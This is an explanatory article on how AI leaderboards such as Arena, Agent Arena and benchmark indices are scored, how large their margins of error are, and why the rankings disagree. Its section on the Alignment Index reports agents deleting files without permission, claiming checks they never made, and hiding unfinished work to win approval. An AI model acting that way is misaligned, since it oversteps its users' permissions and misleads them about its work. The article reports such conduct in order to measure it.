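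The effect on the leaderboard was small because about 89% of the votes in the main data were between unrelated models. Correcting for it moved no model by more than three places. The current top two are both Gemini 4 models, but the correction wouldn't change the 51% for them either. Even a multiplier of 1.37 would widen their seven-point gap to less than ten points, which still gives 51% after rounding.

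The ranking formula's error matters more to a company that wants to know how often its new version beats the old one. In simulations by Bakshi and colleagues, about 260 direct votes between two versions gave their win rate with a typical error of three percentage points. Using votes against other opponents left an error of 2.5 points, which more votes could not reduce because it came from the formula.

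### How Agent Arena scores a session

Comparing two answers side by side is practical for an email but not for a website that takes an agent an hour to build. Arena launched Agent Arena in June 2026 for these longer tasks. A user gives a task to one agent, which can search the web, write files and run commands. Arena picks the model at random for each session and doesn't reveal its name, even afterwards.

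Arena (2026) counted 160,480 tasks in one week before the launch. Writing code was the largest group (17.5%), followed by research (10.8%) and planning or brainstorming (10.6%). About three quarters of sessions used at least one tool.

The ranking combines what users say with what happens during the work. Arena (2026) gives equal weight to four signals:

| Signal | What improves the score |
| --- | --- |
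| Task completion | The user's last click on the approve or disapprove button for a task is an approval |
| Praise vs complaint | The user's messages contain more explicit praise than explicit complaint |
| Steerability | The model needs few corrections, and fixes a mistake as soon as the user points it out |
| Bash reliability | Few of the model's typed commands fail through its own fault |

Arena changed two of these signals in autumn 2026 because the old versions didn't reward models for avoiding mistakes. Steerability used to cover only the reply after a correction, so a model that made more mistakes had more chances to score. The command signal used to measure how quickly a model recovered from a failed command, which gave no credit to a model whose commands all worked. An LLM judge now decides which failures were the model's fault. The original index also had a fifth signal, for calling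 tools that don't exist, which is not among the current four.

Arena calls its method causal tracing. For each signal, the method compares the average result in a model's sessions with the average across all models. This comparison is fair because Arena assigns models at random, so none systematically gets easier tasks or more patient users. The calculation also corrects for models that Arena picks more often than others, and gives recent sessions more weight.

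Suppose three models complete 70%, 60% and 50% of their tasks. The average is 60%, so their scores on this signal are +10, 0 and −10 points. If a fourth model that completes 90% joins, the average rises to 67.5% and the first model's score drops to +2.5, although its work hasn't changed. In Arena's autumn 2026 chart *Net Improvement x Cost/task from real Agent Mode tasks*, Claude Opus 5.5 scored +20.35%, GPT-6 Astra +15.15%, and GPT-6 Luna at low effort −4.80%.

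By 22 November, Arena was showing the results in points. Claude Fable 5.2 led the Coding Index with 1,487, 107 points ahead of Claude Opus 5.5. Nobody compared the two models' work side by side, so the win-rate formula doesn't apply to this gap, even though the scores look like those on the text leaderboard. The order also depends on which signal is used, since Claude Sonnet 5.5 was third on the index but first for task completion.

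Unlike voters in battles, Agent Arena users see only one model's work, so they may approve a mediocre result without knowing that another model would have done better. The completion signal also depends on who clicks the buttons. If disappointed users close the page without clicking, a model's success rate will look too high, and comparisons will be unfair if this happens more often with some models than others. Arena may also switch models mid-session when a reply is likely to fail, so not every session is the work of a single model.

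### What the Alignment Index counts

The Arena Alignment Index, introduced in October 2026, uses the same kind of sessions to look for misconduct. Arena counts three kinds of failure:

- **Unauthorised action.** The agent goes beyond the user's request or its permissions, for example by deleting files without asking.
- **False attribution.** The agent attributes something to the user that the evidence contradicts, such as an approval that the user never gave.
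- **Deceptive completion.** The agent claims that a task is complete when it isn't.

The first index covered 27 models and 90,000 sessions. GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and Grok 4.7 were among the best, and newer generations generally did better than older ones. But Arena found that some leading models deleted files without permission or claimed to have made checks they hadn't.

HANDBOOK.md tests for similar failures using rules that Surge AI wrote in advance, so a program can check whether an agent broke them. In a real session, someone has to work out what the user wanted and what the agent was allowed to do, which leaves more room for error.

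The same session can also count in a model's favour in Agent Arena and against it in the Alignment Index. An agent that hides unfinished work may persuade the user to click "approve", which raises its task completion score. If Arena later detects the false claim, the Alignment Index counts the session as a deceptive completion.

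## How large must a gap between two models be to mean anything?

Every published score depends partly on luck. If the evaluator had picked other tasks, run the model again or polled different voters, the score would have been slightly higher or lower. A gap between two models is good evidence of a real difference only when luck alone would rarely produce one that large.

### The margin on a benchmark score

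IFBench has 294 prompts, but its authors could have written thousands more of the same kind. Most people who look at an IFBench score want to know how a model would do on all of them, so the 294 prompts are a sample, much like the people in an opinion poll. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends printing the standard error, the typical size of the sampling error, next to every score. For a pass-or-fail test it is

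SE = √(p(1 − p) / n)

where p is the share of tasks that the model passed and n is the number of tasks. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors either side of the score. If evaluators drew many sets of tasks and calculated an interval from each, about 95% of the intervals would contain the model's true pass rate.

For a score of 83% on IFBench, the standard error is √(0.83 × 0.17 / 294), or 2.2 points, so the 95% margin of error is about 4.3 points either way. Grok 4.3's 0.4-point lead in Artificial Analysis's results is about a tenth of that, so it doesn't show that Grok 4.3 is better than the two models behind it.

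Many of the newer tests are much smaller and have wider margins. These are for one attempt per task:

| Test | Tasks | Score | 95% margin |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| IFBench | 294 | 83% | ±4.3 points |
| GDP.pdf | 100 | 56% | ±9.7 points |
| ComplexConstraints | 75 | 74% | ±10.0 points |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | 66 | 50% | ±12.1 points |

Halving the margin of error takes four times as many tasks. Miller estimates that a test needs about 1,000 questions to have an 80% chance of detecting a three-point difference between two models.

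The formula also assumes that the tasks are unrelated. On DROP, a reading test with several questions about each passage, Miller found that the correct standard error was three times what the formula gives. AA-Briefcase may have a similar problem, because its 91 tasks come from only four business projects. A model that happens to suit one project could do well on many tasks at once.

### What repeats can and can't reduce

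A model may pass a task on one attempt and fail it on the next. The evaluator may also have happened to choose tasks that suit the model. Repeating the test reduces only the luck of the attempts:

SE² = (variation between tasks + variation between attempts / k) / n

Here k is the number of attempts per task. Miller works through a case in which the model's chance of success is spread evenly from 0 to 100% across the tasks. The two kinds of variation are then 1/12 and 1/6, which gives these margins for a test with 66 tasks:

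| Attempts per task | 95% margin |
| --- | --- |
| 1 | ±12.1 points |
| 2 | ±9.8 points |
| 3 | ±9.0 points |
| 5 | ±8.2 points |
| Unlimited | ±7.0 points |

Only more tasks would bring the margin below seven points.

Counting every attempt as a new task therefore makes the margin too small, because answers to the same prompt tend to succeed or fail together. Artificial Analysis makes five attempts at each IFBench prompt, and putting n = 1,470 into the formula gives a margin of 1.9 points. The correct figure is somewhere between 1.9 and 4.3 points.

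Making the model less random doesn't solve the problem either. At a temperature of zero, the model may always pass a task it used to pass 60% of the time, and always fail one it used to pass 40% of the time. In one of Miller's examples, this triples the variation between tasks, which repeated runs can't reduce.

The choice of tasks doesn't matter to someone who cares only about the tasks being tested. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) gives the example of a driving theory test whose questions are all public. If a model solves a famous open problem, one success is enough.

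Readers should also check what a published error bar represents. The error bars in Epoch AI's main charts extend one standard error in each direction, so they are about half as long as 95% confidence intervals would be.

### Comparing two models on the same tasks

If two models take the same test and the tasks happen to be easy, both models score higher and the gap between them hardly changes. Statisticians make use of this with a paired comparison, which measures the difference between the models on each task.

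Suppose Model A passes 60 of 100 tasks and Model B passes 52. The margin of the eight-point gap depends on how often the two models get different results:

| | Only A passes | Only B passes | 95% margin of the gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Models that mostly agree | 12 tasks | 4 tasks | ±7.7 points |
| Models that often disagree | 28 tasks | 20 tasks | ±13.5 points |

The gap is just large enough to be meaningful in the first row and far too small in the second. Readers need the results for each task to tell which row applies, but many leaderboards don't publish them.

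Wang analysed results for more than 100,000 pairs of models and found that, as a rule of thumb, when two models take the same test with one attempt per task, the standard error of the gap between their scores is about the same as that of a single model's score. If the models had taken tests with different questions, it would be about 1.4 times as large.

Most of the error that remains in a paired comparison is usually variation between attempts, so pairing works especially well with repeats. Wang illustrates this with HumanEval, a test of 164 Python problems, for models that score about 50%:

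| Comparison | Smallest gap that counts |
| --- | --- |
| Unpaired, one attempt | 11 points |
| Unpaired, average of many attempts | 8 points |
| Paired, one attempt | 8 points |
| Paired, average of many attempts | 2 to 4 points |

These findings come from tests with right and wrong answers, so they may not hold where an LLM judge marks a rubric.

### Margins on arena scores

An arena score has a margin because a different set of votes would have given a different score. Souissi (2026), in *Google prend la tête, un seul classement ne suffit plus*, gives these scores from Arena's text leaderboard of 6 November:

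| Model | Score | Interval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 1,526 ± 9 | 1,517 to 1,535 |
| Muse Wonder | 1,513 ± 7 | 1,506 to 1,520 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 1,505 ± 6 | 1,499 to 1,511 |

The margin of error for a gap between two models is the square root of the sum of their squared margins. For the top two models in the table, Gemini 4 Carbon and Muse Wonder, this is √(9² + 7²), or about 11 points. Gemini 4 Carbon's 13-point lead is larger than that, so it is probably real, though it corresponds to a win rate of only 52%. Muse Wonder's eight-point lead over Claude Opus 5.5 is within their combined margin of nine points, so either model could be stronger.

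The combined margin is approximate because it treats the errors in the two scores as independent, whereas Arena estimates all the scores together from overlapping sets of opponents. Wang points out that one margin per model can't be exact for every pair.

Under the Bradley-Terry formula, a model that faces equally strong opponents with known scores has a margin of error of roughly 680/√n points after n votes, ignoring ties. A margin of nine points therefore takes about 5,700 votes, and a margin of six takes about 13,000. New models have few votes at first, so their scores are the least certain.

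### Why "first" is often a tie

LMArena calls a model's range of plausible ranks its rank spread and defines it as follows:

- **Best rank:** one plus the number of models whose intervals lie entirely above this model's interval.
- **Worst rank:** one plus the number of other models whose intervals reach above the bottom of this model's interval.

If the leaderboard contained only the three models in the last table, the rank spread would be 1 to 2 for Gemini 4 Carbon, 1 to 3 for Muse Wonder and 2 to 3 for Claude Opus 5.5, so either Gemini 4 Carbon or Muse Wonder could be first.

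This rule is stricter than the combined margin. Under it, Gemini 4 Carbon and Muse Wonder count as tied because their intervals overlap, and the intervals would overlap until the gap reached 16 points. But it is unlikely that one model scored far too high by chance while the other scored far too low. Overlapping intervals therefore don't prove a tie, and the gap still needs to be checked.

LMArena used to publish only each model's best possible rank. That favoured models with wide confidence intervals, which are often new. When it began publishing the full range of possible ranks, four entries on its example leaderboard, Gemini 2.5 Pro and three versions of Claude, could have been first.

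Lower down, models are often even closer together. On 22 November 2026, the models in sixth to tenth place on Arena's text leaderboard were within three points of one another. If the margins of error were similar to those in early November, the order of these five models doesn't show which is better.

### How few votes can change the leader

In *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings*, Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025) looked for the smallest number of votes whose removal would put a different model first. They couldn't try every combination, so they estimated how much each vote affected the gap between two models, removed the most influential votes and recalculated the ranking.

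Removing two votes from a Chatbot Arena dataset of 57,477 swapped the top two models, both versions of GPT-4. In both votes, one of the GPT-4 versions had lost to a far weaker model, ranked 43rd or 45th. Such upsets have a large effect because, under the Bradley-Terry formula, when a model has a 90% chance of winning, a loss lowers its score nine times as much as a win raises it.

Oyarhoseini, Lin and Karimi (2026), in *A Unified Perturbation Framework for Analyzing Leaderboard Stability and Manipulation*, also tried reversing votes and adding new ones. The table shows how many changes were enough to replace the leader:

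| Data | Total votes or games | Removed (Huang and colleagues) | Removed (Oyarhoseini and colleagues) | Reversed (Oyarhoseini and colleagues) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chatbot Arena | 57,477 | 2 | 5 | 3 |
| Vision Arena | About 29,850 | 28 | 50 | 25 |
| WebDev Arena | 10,501 | 18 | 179 | 12 |
| MT-bench, judged by experts | 3,355 | 92 | 92 | 46 |
| NBA basketball | 109,892 | 17 | 24 | 15 |

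The two studies' counts differ because both use shortcuts that find a set of votes large enough to change the leader, but not always the smallest such set. Huang and colleagues suggest that MT-bench is more stable because it uses expert judges and 80 carefully designed questions. MT-bench also compares only six models, so the gap between the top models may have been wider.

No one would lose the two most influential votes by accident. Oyarhoseini and colleagues found that 30 random changes to the Chatbot Arena data left the order of all 64 models almost the same. Moving one model clearly ahead of another, with no overlap between their intervals, took 13 times as many changes on average as changing their order alone, though often still less than 1% of the votes.

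The vote-removal study examined the worst case, and its researchers explained why in a keynote at ICML, a machine-learning conference. People use a ranking to predict how models will do on future tasks, and the votes are never a perfect random sample of those tasks. If a tiny share of the votes determines which model ranks first, a slightly different group of users might have put another model there. Tamara Broderick, the senior author, told MIT News in February 2026 that some of the influential votes looked like errors, perhaps because the voter misclicked or wasn't paying attention. The team suggests asking voters how confident they are.

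Arena's filter for abnormal voting patterns wouldn't catch one misclick by a careful voter. In *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, LMArena replied to a related criticism by arguing that identical copies of a model get scores within a reasonable confidence interval.

The vote-removal results are a strong argument against reading ranks without margins. They cast less doubt on the scores, because removing two votes out of 57,477 can reverse only a very small gap. Margins don't solve the problem completely, because Huang and colleagues also found arenas where one model was alone in first place even after they allowed for confidence intervals, but no longer was once they removed a small share of votes.

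Removing a whole model can change the rankings much more. When Oyarhoseini and colleagues removed the most influential model from the Chatbot Arena data, along with the 6.2% of votes that involved it, 28 other models changed rank, one of them by ten places. This matters because arenas retire old models.

### Why the top score is usually too high

Suppose ten models would each pass 80% of all possible prompts like those in IFBench. On the actual 294 prompts, some will score 78% and others 82%. If their errors are independent, the highest of the ten scores will be about 83.6% on average, although the model that gets it is no better than the rest. In practice the effect is smaller, because models tend to fail the same prompts.

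The top-ranked model's score tends to overstate its ability, because luck helps determine which model ranks first. Statisticians call this the winner's curse. It affects private benchmarks too, because keeping the questions secret doesn't remove luck from the scores. The same bias arises when a developer tests many variants of a model and publishes the best score.

Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026), in *SOTA or Luck?*, measured the effect on SWE-bench Verified, a test of 500 software tasks:

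1. They drew a random sample of about 270 tasks, in which a task could appear more than once, and ranked the models on it.
2. They noted how far the winner's score on the sample exceeded the same model's score on the full test.
3. They repeated this 5,000 times, took the average and scaled it down, because a score on the full test depends less on luck.

In February 2026, two of the 173 entries shared the lead with 79.2%. The correction lowered their score by 0.9 points, to 78.3%. The record on this test rose 13 times in 2025, and seven of those rises were smaller than 0.9 points. Based on 80% ranges, 13 models were too close to the leaders for the test to separate them, and with 95% ranges the number rises to 24.

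The correction was largest for LiveBench's instruction-following questions, where the researchers had results for 81 models on only 50 tasks. The top score fell from 86.8% to 82.9%, and the leading group contained 19 models. On the telecom part of τ²-Bench, the leader lost only 0.2 points and stayed clearly ahead.

To check the method, Xu and colleagues repeatedly split each of 14 benchmarks in half, picked the winner on one half and tested it on the other. The winner's score on the first half was off by an average of 2.4 points before the correction and 0.7 after it. The method accounts only for the choice of tasks, and it can overcorrect when the real differences between models are about as large as the noise.

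### A rule for published gaps

For two models that have taken the same test once, ignore any gap smaller than

100 / √n percentage points

where n is the number of tasks. This is the 95% margin for a score near 50%, and by Wang's rule of thumb it also roughly fits the gap between two models. It is too strict for scores near 0 or 100%. With k attempts per task, the threshold could be as low as 100 / √(n × k), but it is usually higher. For arena scores, use the combined margin.

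| Published gap | Size | Threshold | Verdict |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ComplexConstraints: Gemini 4 Hydrogen over Gemini 4 Neon | 0.8 points | 11.5 | No evidence of a difference |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0, three attempts: GPT-6 Astra over Claude Fable 5.1 | 7.1 points | 7.1 to 12.3 | Borderline at best |
| AutomationBench-AA, tasks fully completed: GPT-6 Astra over Claude Fable 5.1 | 9.5 points | 3.9 | Real difference |

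The lead of a model that has just taken first place should exceed the threshold by a comfortable margin before it is treated as meaningful, because the model's score is probably a little too high. The threshold also accounts only for chance, not for differences in testers, harnesses or effort settings.

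## How far do arena rankings and independent test results disagree?

In the first week of November 2026, Gemini 4 Carbon was first on both the Artificial Analysis index and Arena's text leaderboard. Below first place, the two lists had much less in common. Souissi compared where five models stood on the index on 8 November and on Arena on 6 November:

| Model | Index rank | Arena text rank | Change |
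| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 2 | 4 | 2 places lower |
| GPT-6 Astra | 3 | 36 | 33 places lower |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 4 | 24 | 20 places lower |
| Muse Wonder | 8 | 3 | 5 places higher |

Souissi finds it paradoxical that OpenAI's models do better on standardised tests than in people's votes. Meta's Muse Wonder shows the opposite pattern.

GPT-6 Astra also does well outside the index. In September it ranked first in Android Developers' *Leaderboard Archive* (2026), a test of 30 Android programming tasks. Google, which builds competing models, runs the test. GPT-6 Astra solved 28% of the tasks, though the confidence interval is 13% to 42%.

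The gap for Muse Wonder is probably larger than the table suggests. At the end of October, Artificial Analysis' *LLM Leaderboard* listed two versions, Muse Wonder Full with 50 points and Muse Wonder with 43. The eighth place in the table fits the Full version, but the version near the top of Arena's text leaderboard is plain Muse Wonder, which was 11th on the Artificial Analysis index when each model is counted once.

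The OpenAI gaps look larger than they are, partly because Arena's list is much longer. It keeps older models and sometimes lists the same model at two effort settings. On 22 November, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.7 each held two of the top 15 places on Arena, and neither was in the index's ranking. Among 18 models on both lists, GPT-6 Astra is third on the index and about 11th on Arena, a gap of eight places compared with 33 on the full lists.

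Arena scores are also close together. In the same week, GLM-5.3 was 30th with 1,482 points, according to *AI大模型周榜* (2026), a weekly summary of Arena's results by the Chinese technology site IT之家. That is only 45 points below Gemini 4 Carbon, which should therefore win about 56% of votes between the two. A model ranked a few places lower than another would do only slightly worse.

### Measuring agreement with Kendall's tau

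Kendall's tau is a measure of agreement between two rankings. It looks at every possible pair of models and checks whether both lists put the same one ahead:

tau = (pairs that agree − pairs that disagree) / all pairs

Tau is 1 when two rankings are identical and −1 when one is the reverse of the other. When tau is 0, the rankings disagree on as many pairs of models as they agree on.

Souissi's five models form ten pairs. The index and Arena agree on six of them:

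- Gemini 4 Carbon is ahead of each of the other four models.
- Claude Opus 5.5 is ahead of GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol.

They disagree on four:

- Muse Wonder is behind Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol on the index but ahead of all three on Arena.
- GPT-6 Astra is ahead of GPT-6.1 Sol on the index but behind it on Arena.

So tau is (6 − 4) / 10, or 0.2.

But Souissi picked these models to illustrate a contrast, and a different five could have given a very different result. The 18 models on both lists are a better basis. Eight of them scored 43 or more on the index at the end of October: the five in the table, Gemini 4 Argon, Claude Fable 5.1 and Kimi K3.1 Pro. The other ten scored between 6 and 32, and range from GLM-5.3 and Gemini 3.8 Flash down to small models such as Nemotron 3.5 Lightning. With Arena's order from 22 November, the result is:

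| Pairs | Agree | Disagree | Tau |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Both models in the top eight | 16 | 12 | 0.14 |
| One in the top eight, one in the other ten | 75 | 5 | 0.88 |
| Both in the other ten | 41 | 3 | 0.84 |
| All 153 pairs | 132 | 20 | 0.73 |

One pair of models is tied on the index, so it counts as neither agreement nor disagreement. The ranks of GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol are from 6 November, but moving each by a few places would change the overall tau by only a few hundredths.

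The two rankings are therefore similar across the full list but barely match among the top eight. Most pairs in the full list are easy to rank. Almost any test or group of voters would put GPT-6 Astra, with 57 points on the index, ahead of Nemotron 3 Ultra, with 12. The top eight span only 16 points on the index and roughly 50 on Arena, so small differences in what each list measures can change their order.

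Adding weak models raises tau even if the top models' rankings don't change. In late November, Artificial Analysis' *LLM Leaderboard* gave IBM's three small Granite 4.2 models 5 or 6 points each, and Arena ranked them 246th, 304th and 305th. Including them would raise the overall tau from 0.73 to 0.79 but wouldn't help anyone choose between GPT-6 Astra and Muse Wonder.

### Published correlations with Arena

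Other researchers have compared Arena's ranking with automatic ones, and the results depend on the models and the method. *Mediocrity is the key for LLM as a Judge Anchor Selection* (Don-Yehiya, Yehudai and colleagues, March 2026) compared LLM judges' rankings of 22 models with Arena's. The researchers used 750 prompts, including difficult software and maths questions and 250 creative writing requests. To save money, tests of this kind usually compare every model with one fixed opponent, called the anchor, rather than with every other model. The researchers tried each of the 22 models as the anchor.

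With DeepSeek-V3 as the judge, Kendall's tau between its ranking and Arena's averaged 0.48, so the two rankings ordered about 74% of model pairs the same way. Tau ranged from 0.32 to 0.58 depending on the anchor, the model that all the others were compared against. The worst anchor was o3, the strongest model in the set. It beat all the others on about 500 of the 750 prompts, and those prompts are little help in ranking the losing models against each other.

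The anchor method explains only part of the disagreement. Don-Yehiya and colleagues also had the judge compare every pair of models directly, and the rankings based on anchors matched that full ranking with an average tau of 0.90. The judge's rankings agreed with each other much more closely than with the rankings from Arena's voters.

Some older figures look higher. AutoBench, a ranking in which language models grade one another's answers, reported correlations of 87% with the Artificial Analysis index and 77% with Arena when Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.1 were among the newest models. It presented these figures as evidence that its method works.

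These percentages are probably not values of tau, which is usually lower than other correlations for the same data. If they are ordinary correlations (r) between scores that follow a bell curve, the conversion is

tau = (2/π) × arcsin(r)

with the angle in radians. This gives about 0.67 for the index and 0.56 for Arena. The second figure isn't far from the March result, though AutoBench tested a different set of models.

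AutoBench's ranking, which language models produce, was closer to the index's than to Arena's. This is consistent with automatic tests having something in common that votes don't share, but one comparison is weak evidence for it.

### Different effort settings

Artificial Analysis and Arena often rank the same model at different settings. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 58 points on the Artificial Analysis index at max effort and 52 at high effort. The max-effort version ranks second on that index, while the version near the top of Arena's text leaderboard is the high-effort one.

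The other four models in Souissi's comparison have the same setting on both lists. If Claude Opus 5.5 is instead given its score at the high setting, 52, it drops behind GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol on the index, while Arena still ranks it above both. The two lists then agree on the order of only four of the ten pairs, and tau falls from 0.2 to −0.2. The same change lowers tau from 0.14 to zero for the top eight models in the longer comparison.

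A chat leaderboard has a practical reason to run models at a lower effort setting. In Artificial Analysis's tests, Claude Opus 5.5 took almost 11 minutes to begin its answer at max effort, compared with about half a minute at high. Few people would wait that long for a routine email. But Arena doesn't use a lower setting for every model. It runs GPT-6 Astra at max, which took about four minutes to begin its answer in the same tests.

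The effort setting can matter more than the choice of model. Claude Sonnet 5.5 scored 54 on the index at max effort, 41 at high and 25 at low. It ranked third at max and 12th at high in Agent Arena's coding ranking on 22 November.

Even the setting labels can differ between sources. For the same leaderboard in the same week, Arena's own page lists Gemini 4 Neon at xHigh, while IT之家 gives the setting as High. Comparing two rankings therefore requires checking the setting for each model, and a missing label may not mean the highest one.

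### Other arena rankings

The next table adds two more Arena rankings, for building websites and for coding in Agent Arena, and compares them with the index and with scores on Surge AI's HANDBOOK.md Agents. The index scores are from the end of October and use each model's highest effort setting, except for two newer models. The other figures are from late November unless marked, and a dash means a figure is missing.

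| Model | Index score | HANDBOOK.md Agents | Arena text rank | Arena websites rank | Agent Arena coding rank |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 65 (late November) | Tied for first | 8 | 1 | 1 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 62 (late November) | – | – | 5 | 6 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 59 | 49.8% | 1 | 4 | 7 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 58 | Tied for first | 5 | 2 | 2 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 57 | – | 36 (6 November) | 7 | 8 |
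| GPT-6.1 Sol | 55 | – | 24 (6 November) | 10 | 13 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 54 | 47.7% | – | 3 | 3 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 50 | 36.6% | 2 | Not in top 10 | Not in top 15 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 49 | – | 9 | Not in top 10 | 10 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 46 | – | 29 | 17 | 24 |
| Muse Wonder | 43 | – | 4 | Not in top 10 | – |
| Gemini 4 Neon | – | 52.3% (tied for first) | 3 | 6 | 4 |

The table has no column for IFBench because the leaders Artificial Analysis names on that test are all older models. It also has no column for Arena's instruction-following category, which was not among Arena's main leaderboards in November.

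By late November the index and Arena's text leaderboard no longer had even the same model in first place. Claude Fable 5.2 led the index by several points but ranked eighth on the text leaderboard, 25 points behind Gemini 4 Carbon.

Six models have an index score and a rank on all three Arena leaderboards: Claude Fable 5.2, Gemini 4 Carbon, Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol and Kimi K3.1 Pro. The websites and coding leaderboards have them in the same order as the index, except that Claude Opus 5.5 is ahead of Gemini 4 Carbon, so tau is 0.87 for both. For the text leaderboard, tau is 0.47.

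The comparison covers only six models, but the difference is striking because all three leaderboards depend at least partly on ordinary users. User-based rankings can evidently agree closely with tests when the tasks resemble those in the tests, which here include a lot of coding.

Gemini 4 Argon has the largest gap in the other direction. It ranks second for text but outside the top 15 for agent coding, and it scores 13 points lower than Gemini 4 Carbon on HANDBOOK.md Agents. It does somewhat better in Agent Arena's overall ranking, which covers all kinds of work. Argon was 11th there, behind Claude Fable 5.2 (first), Neon (second) and Carbon (fourth), according to *Gemini 4 系列包揽 Arena 文本榜前三* (杨, 2026).

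IT之家 reported Neon in third place in Agent Arena in the same week. The two reports probably used different scales, since IT之家 lists percentages of net improvement and Arena had introduced a new index on 18 November. The order of Neon and Claude Opus 5.5 is uncertain anyway, because their percentages were close, at 18.3% and 19.1%.

OpenAI's models also change rank when a different set of text prompts is used. When Arena counted only votes on prompts about software and IT, GPT-6.1 Sol was 11th and GPT-6 Astra 15th. In that ranking, GPT-6 Astra was only 22 points behind Gemini 4 Carbon, so it would be expected to win about 47% of votes between the two.

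That is a large change in rank, but it hardly improves the agreement with the index. Among the same top eight models, only one more pair is in the same order in both rankings, which raises tau from 0.14 to 0.21. Gemini 4 Argon and Muse Wonder are second and third on software prompts too, well above their places in the index. The subject of the prompt therefore explains only a small part of the disagreement, at least for short chat answers.

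### Instruction following compared with both

IFBench scores cluster by developer and match neither Arena's ranking nor the index. The next table compares the scores Ai2 published in May 2026 with Arena's text leaderboard. The April ranks come from MUFG Americas' *ArenaAI global ranking of top 40 AI language models* (2026).

| Models | IFBench, May | Best Arena text rank, 8 April | Entries in Arena's top 15, 22 November |
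| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Grok (xAI) | 81.3% to 82.9% | 4 | 0 |
| Gemini (Google) | 77.1% to 78.0% | 3 | 4 |
| GPT (OpenAI) | 73.9% to 75.9% | 6 | 0 |
| Claude (Anthropic) | 54.3% to 58.6% | 1 | 8 |

The other three entries in the November top 15 are from Meta. Claude models hold the most places near the top of Arena, although their IFBench scores are the lowest of the four families. Grok has the highest IFBench scores and holds none of those places.

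Grok's results on the two lists differ partly because they come from different times. In the spring, Grok did well on both. Three versions of Grok 4.20 were in Arena's top ten in April, about a month before Ai2 published the IFBench scores. Newer models from other companies have since pushed xAI's older ones down Arena's ranking. Grok 4.1 Thinking, for instance, fell from 12th in April to 60th in November.

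The result for Claude is stronger. Two entries for Claude Opus 4.6 ranked first and second on Arena in April. The next version, Claude Opus 4.7, scored between 54% and 59% on IFBench in May, and at high effort it still ranked tenth on Arena in late November. Arena voters either don't mind whatever IFBench penalises in this model or value something else more.

Four models have both a May score on IFBench and an April rank on Arena, if small differences in version and effort are ignored:

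| Model | IFBench | Arena text rank |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Grok 4.20 (reasoning) | 82.9% | 7 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 78.0% | 10 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 77.1% | 3 |
| GPT-5.4 | 73.9% | 6 |

The lists agree on the order of two of the six pairs, so tau is −0.33. With so few models, and less than a point between the two Gemini scores, this is not evidence that the rankings are really opposed, but it doesn't suggest much agreement either.

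IFBench results don't match the Artificial Analysis index any better. In May, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro tied at 57 points on the index, although Gemini led by at least 18 points on IFBench, which was still one of the index's tests. MiniMax-M3 was joint second on IFBench in Artificial Analysis's November ranking, but a few weeks earlier it had scored only 19 on the index, 40 points below the leader.

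Arena's votes on instruction-following prompts do not seem to be closer to IFBench results than its votes on all prompts. LMArena's *Leaderboard Overview* has a table of ranks by category from January 2026. If its seventh column is instruction following, as LMArena's usual order of categories implies, two versions of Claude Opus 4.5 were first and second in that category, up from fifth and fourth overall. Grok 4.1 Thinking was 14th, down from second overall. Grok's developer, xAI, later did best on IFBench, and Claude's developer, Anthropic, did worst.

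Arena's rankings overlap more with results from Surge AI's ComplexConstraints. Gemini 4 Carbon, Argon and Neon, the top three on Arena's text leaderboard in late November, were all within four points of the top score on that test. But Gemini 4 Hydrogen, which had the top score, was joint 18th on Arena.

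## Why do voters and tests rank the same models differently?

A model can rank differently in votes and tests for four main reasons. Style affects votes, most prompts on Arena are not very hard, voters miss some errors, and a vote on a short answer is weak evidence about long tasks.

### Length, formatting and tone

LMSYS, the research group that ran Chatbot Arena at the time, measured the effect of style on votes in August 2024. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) gives a coefficient for each way in which two answers can differ:

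| Difference between the answers | Coefficient | In Arena points |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Length | 0.249 | 43 |
| Lists | 0.031 | 5 |
| Headings | 0.024 | 4 |
| Bold text | 0.019 | 3 |

Multiplying a coefficient by 174 converts it to Arena points. LMSYS put the four features on a common scale, where one unit is presumably one standard deviation, a fairly typical difference. If two equally strong models differ in answer length by one unit, the one with longer answers should win about 56% of votes. Formatting matters much less. When LMSYS left length out of the calculation, the coefficient for lists rose to 0.111, probably because long answers tend to contain more lists.

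Style control, the adjustment for these features, moved some models a long way:

| Model | Overall rank | With style control | Rank on hard prompts | With style control |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 | 10 | 14 | 7 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 6 | 6 | 4 | 3 |
| GPT-4o mini | 6 | 11 | 4 | 11 |
| Grok-2 mini | 6 | 18 | 5 | 13 |

The two small models at the bottom of the table lost the most, while ChatGPT-4o stayed first on both lists. LMSYS warns that the longer answer may also be the better one.

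Tone also matters to voters. In *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* (April 2025), Chen, Chiang and colleagues used a language model to label the tone of answers on Chatbot Arena. Very cheerful answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time, and neutral answers beat mildly negative ones just as often. Very negative answers beat neutral ones 54% of the time, perhaps because some users ask a chatbot to make fun of them.

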